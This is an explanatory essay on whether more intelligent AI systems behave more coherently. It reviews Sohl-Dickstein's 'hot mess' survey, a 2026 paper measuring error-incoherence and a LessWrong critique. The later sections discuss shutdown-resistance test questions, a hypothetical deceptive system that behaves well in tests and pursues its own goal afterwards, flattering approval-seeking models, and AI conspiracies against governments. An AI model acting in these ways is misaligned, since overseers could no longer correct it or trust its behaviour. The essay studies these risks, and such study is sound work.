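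The reported failure rate doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and different agents may have failed for different reasons. A full record of each run would show whether the agent opened the message and whether the pickup ever appeared in its plan. Testers could then add a clear reminder. If the agents began to arrange the pickup, they had probably lacked information or attention before. If they acknowledged the reminder and still did nothing, it would be more plausible that they didn't care, though a faulty calendar tool could produce the same result.

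Asking an agent why it failed would help less, because a language model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added numbers was. Even a complete record of messages and actions would leave some doubt about what the model's internal states represented. To resolve it, researchers would need to change those states and see whether the behaviour changed, as they did with the spider and the ant.

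Severe incompetence can come from ignorance, a bad goal, or failure to carry out a good goal reliably. A more knowledgeable model should be less likely to fail from ignorance, so the critics are right to expect misunderstandings to become rarer. But knowledge alone does not correct a bad goal or make a system carry out a good one reliably.

### Intelligence and moral status

A mind whose abilities don't follow the human pattern also raises a question about how people should treat it. Most people think a being's interests matter morally if it is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences such as pain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that a strange intelligence may have intelligent behaviour without sentience, or the reverse, even though the two often go together in people and familiar animals. Intelligent behaviour may therefore be a less reliable sign of sentience in such a mind.

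If intelligence matters morally for its own sake, an AI system could deserve moral consideration for being highly intelligent in its own way, however little it resembles a person. But if intelligence matters only as a sign of sentience, or of membership in a moral community, intelligent behaviour by an AI system would be much weaker evidence of either than the same behaviour by a person. Schneider likewise argues in *Big tech doesn’t want AI to become conscious* (iai News) that AI could be far more intelligent than people without ever being conscious.

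An infant can't plan or do arithmetic, but few people doubt that it feels pain. If ability is a poor guide to sentience in a mind unlike ours, a chatbot's foolish mistakes are also poor evidence that it feels nothing.

Recognising that an AI system had moral status would not settle how to treat it. Schwitzgebel (2026) suggests in *Strange Intelligence* that future AI persons might deserve the same rights as humans while living in ways that our moral rules were not designed for. In one of his thought experiments, beings can divide and merge whenever they like. If one split into a thousand copies the day before an election and merged again the day after, a rule of one vote per person would not determine whether it was entitled to one vote or a thousand.

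## Whether more intelligent systems behave more consistently

Bostrom's paperclip machine is dangerous partly because it pursues its goal so consistently. People are less consistent, and the same person may save for retirement and gamble. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that greater intelligence tends to make behaviour less coherent, meaning that it fits one consistent set of goals less well. If he is right, very intelligent machines will fail more often by making mistakes than by consistently pursuing the wrong goal.

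He gave several reasons for expecting this. Humans seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they often undermine their own plans. When a language model does something unexpected, it is rarely pursuing a clear goal of its own, and rewording the request slightly may change its behaviour. Complex systems are also harder to control than simple ones, and making every action serve one goal requires a great deal of control.

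### A survey of animals, people, organisations and AI models

To test the hypothesis, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the raters had also written a list. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters his hypothesis.

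Raters were told to judge intelligence as capability, separate from competence, ignoring how well something used its intelligence. A brilliant but disorganised person could therefore rank high in intelligence. If raters had counted effectiveness as part of intelligence, the two rankings would probably have agreed more.

Sohl-Dickstein phrased the question about coherence in three ways. He asked how well one could explain something's behaviour as optimising a single fixed utility function (a formula that scores outcomes by desirability), how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how little it undermined itself.

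Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Raters also considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures of about the same intelligence. They largely agreed about intelligence, but their rankings of coherence differed widely. Sohl-Dickstein found the trend too strong for this disagreement to explain, but he warned that the raters may have understood the question differently.

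The three phrasings can lead to different answers. The goal of providing for her young explains most of what a digger wasp does, so she should rank high on the first two. But a wasp that inspects her burrow again every time an experimenter moves the cricket wastes effort, which counts against her on the third. A thermostat seems to pursue a single goal mainly because it does so little. Sohl-Dickstein adds that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because we understand fewer of their actions.

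How people chose the entries may also have produced part of the pattern, especially for organisations. Organisations that are neither clever nor well coordinated rarely become famous, so a list of well-known ones leaves most of them out. The less clever organisations on the list will then tend to be well coordinated, even if the two qualities are unrelated among organisations in general.

The survey is therefore better evidence of how a few researchers see intelligence and coherence than of how the two are related. Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot experiment and suggested replacing opinions with measurements. Researchers might estimate how much of an animal's time or food goes to activities unrelated to survival and reproduction, or check how much an AI model's performance changes when a task changes slightly.

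### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and several colleagues made such a measurement in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). They gave AI models the same tasks many times and separated the errors that recurred from those that varied. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Sohl-Dickstein now works.

They used a standard equation from statistics:

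Error = Bias² + Variance

For numerical answers, a model's error is the average squared distance between its answers and the correct one. Its bias is the distance between its average answer and the correct one, and its variance is the average squared distance between its answers and their average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so it runs from 0, when a model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes cancel out on average. The table shows three models that each answer a question four times, where the correct answer is 10.

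| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7, 9, 8, 8 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.11 |
| 8, 12, 9, 11 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The third model is the most accurate of the three, although its error-incoherence is the highest possible. The measure describes the kind of errors a model makes, not their size.

The same idea works for tasks without numerical answers. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the options on different attempts. For programming, they recorded which unit tests (small automatic checks) the model's code passed. If the code passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p. The squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is

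p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p

A model that always fails a test has an error-incoherence of 0, while one that fails it once in ten attempts has an error-incoherence of 0.9. So on a single test, error-incoherence rises whenever the model becomes more reliable.

Over many tests, error-incoherence is 0 for a model that always passes the same half of them and 0.5 for a model that passes each test on half of its attempts. An employer could learn which jobs not to give the first model, but could never be sure that the second would do a given job correctly.

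### Errors after longer reasoning

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. These models date from 2025, so the results do not show how GPT-6 Astra or its successors behave. Hägele and colleagues tested them on graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would resist being switched off. They collected at least 30 attempts at each.

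The models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. This held for the science questions, the software repairs and, with some exceptions, the safety questions. In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked a question about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt. A model with a settled aim of staying switched on would presumably have given the same answer each time, unless it was hiding that aim.

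Part of this trend is unsurprising, because models reason longer about harder questions, and their answers vary more when they have to guess. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were substantially less consistent.

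This comparison controls for question difficulty, but it does not prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model that happens to start in the wrong direction may both reason for longer and end up with an unusual answer. On some questions, a short argument may lead to only one plausible answer, while longer arguments can lead to several. Short attempts would then agree more often, whichever model made them.

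A better test is to change the length deliberately. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length alone made errors inconsistent, error-incoherence should have risen. They suspect that a larger budget helps a model correct its mistakes. But they also cite a 2025 experiment in which Ghosal and colleagues extended models' reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" and found that the answers became more varied. Extra reasoning can apparently help or harm, depending on whether the model uses it to correct itself. Unusually long reasoning may often be a sign that an attempt has already gone wrong.

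Averaging several attempts reduces inconsistency but not bias. In the table, the average of 8, 12, 9 and 11 is exactly right, while the average of four sevens is still 7. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities that o4-mini gave on up to 32 attempts at each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. An agent that sends emails or deletes files can't average its attempts so easily, because it may not be able to undo the first one.

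### The effect of model size

Larger models made fewer errors, but their errors were not always more consistent. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on general-knowledge questions, which they grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. On the easiest questions, error-incoherence fell as the models grew. On the hardest, it tended to rise, although the researchers describe this trend as noisy.

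A model's error-incoherence can rise even while its answers become more consistent. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 2, and a larger one has 1 for each. The larger model is better in both respects, but variance makes up half of its error, compared with a quarter of the small model's. This is roughly what happened on the hardest questions, where bias fell at about the same rate as on easy questions but variance fell more slowly.

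Two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, gave broadly similar results, except that Llama 3 did not show the upward trend on the hardest general-knowledge questions. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), a LessWrong post, objects that the abstract emphasised the exceptions, and argues that in most of the experiments errors became more consistent with model size or did not change. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. One of the paper's authors replied that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and counted the 2023 survey as one of the experiments. The survey is weak support because it measured opinions about coherence, not errors.

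The clearest effect of size came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a function by taking short steps downhill. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from new starting points. The larger networks got closer to the minimum, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

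RobertM replied that the small networks failed to reach the bottom because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. The same is true of many biased answers to exam questions. A model that makes the same mistake about chemistry every time may have learned something false. Bias can therefore come from ignorance as well as bad goals, so a large bias alone does not show that a system has the wrong goal.

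### The critics and the authors' reply

RobertM objected mainly to the word "incoherence", which Hägele and colleagues had originally used for their measure. In ordinary English, an incoherent person is muddled or works against their own aims, but the measure captures only how a system's errors vary between attempts. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

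The post gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It is almost always right, but nearly all of its tiny error counts as incoherent. RobertM asked why this should reassure anyone that the model would not pursue a harmful goal. A commenter added that varied behaviour is sometimes the best policy. A good rock-paper-scissors player is deliberately unpredictable, and a novelist using a chatbot for ideas does not want the same idea every time.

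One of the paper's authors accepted some of this in a reply under the post. The author called "coherence" a confusing term and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The author also acknowledged that the experiments had not measured other relevant kinds of coherence, such as whether a model's errors within one attempt all point the same way, and conceded that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence.

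Hägele and colleagues have revised the wording of their paper and the accompanying blog post, bringing it closer to the results. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence", and the post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". The post originally claimed that larger models would not necessarily be "supercoherent", but now claims only that their errors will not necessarily be more coherent.

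A later reply apologised for the hastily written blog post but defended the paper. On the example of the tiny error, it argued that mostly inconsistent errors would be much better than mostly consistent ones. A model with mostly inconsistent errors might pursue a goal it had not been trained for, but it would not keep to that goal over time or across copies of itself. This is a fair answer if the errors researchers measured are like those that will matter later.

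RobertM is concerned about a deceptive system that behaves well during tests and pursues its own goal afterwards. The author replied that such a system would show up as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true in situations where the system acts on its goal, but a science exam may not include any. If its only visible errors in the exam were a few careless ones, the system would look harmless and slightly disorganised.

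Hägele and colleagues note that their tasks contain little of a second kind of bias, in which a model meets its training objective but the objective itself was wrong. This bias barely arises with exam questions, which have definite right answers, but it does arise when human feedback rewards approval instead of correctness. A model that had learned to seek approval perfectly would flatter its users every time. The researchers worry that such errors would come to dominate as models improve, because variance and failures to learn the objective would both shrink. More capable AI might then fail in very consistent ways.

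The two sides also disagree about how far the results extend. RobertM argues that experiments on small models do not justify conclusions about superintelligence. The author replied that errors in machine learning often follow regular trends as models grow, and that measured trends are a better basis for prediction than thought experiments. This is a good general reason to run such experiments, but a trend must be clear before it can be extended. The effect of reasoning length was fairly consistent across the models, while the effect of size changed direction depending on the difficulty of the questions.

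The paper also offers a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, in which each step depends on the state that earlier steps produced. Almost no possible dynamical systems steadily pursue one goal, so Hägele and colleagues think that developers will have to work hard to build one that does. RobertM quoted a reply in which Claude Opus 4.5 pointed out that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. The author accepted the comparison and said that every useful property takes work. The argument gives little idea of what to expect, since developers are already working hard on agents that can complete long tasks, and METR's time horizons show that they are succeeding.

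However, longer time horizons do not contradict the finding about reasoning length. As the author noted, developers are trying to reduce the total number of errors, not to change the share that is inconsistent. A model can succeed at much longer tasks than its predecessor and still be unpredictable when it fails.

### Whether less coherent systems can be more effective

Even if intelligence reduces coherence, more intelligent systems could still be better at achieving their goals. Sohl-Dickstein raised this possibility himself, suggesting that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently would have an effective capability of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies half of it coherently would have an effective capability of 50.

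The units are imaginary, but the calculation shows how much incoherence would cancel an advantage in capability. If capability rose tenfold, coherence would have to fall to a tenth of its earlier level to keep the system from becoming more effective. The survey can't show whether anything like this happens, because a ranking gives the order of the entries but not the distances between them, and because the raters were told to ignore how effectively each entry used its intelligence.

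Familiar examples suggest that capability often matters more than coherence. A commenter on RobertM's post thinks that Google was probably more coherent when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is far more capable now. People's aims are also more confused than an amoeba's, yet people kill huge numbers of amoebas whenever they clean a drain, without needing a consistent plan to do so.

This caveat seriously weakens Sohl-Dickstein's conclusion that people should worry less about an AI system with the wrong goal threatening human existence. Developers and customers select systems for effectiveness, not for intelligence itself. A highly intelligent agent that kept abandoning its tasks would sell badly, so the systems that spread will probably be coherent enough to be useful.

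Sohl-Dickstein's argument is more persuasive about long conspiracies than about accidents. Low coherence should make a conspiracy less likely, because deceiving governments for years would take many actions that all served the same end, and copies of a system whose aims kept changing would get in each other's way. It should do little to prevent accidents, since a single bad action is enough to delete a database. He also thinks that incoherent behaviour would be obvious throughout a system's development, and so less likely to surprise people.

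He allows that the trend might reverse if a system became intelligent enough to examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent, as people perhaps do when they form an organisation around a shared mission. He recommends watching for this and would treat intelligence and coherence rising together in AI models as a warning sign. Measuring error-incoherence alone would not be enough to detect it, because error-incoherence can rise while a model becomes more reliable at every task. Researchers would also have to measure whether a model pursues the same ends in different situations, including ones where nobody has given it a correct answer to aim for.
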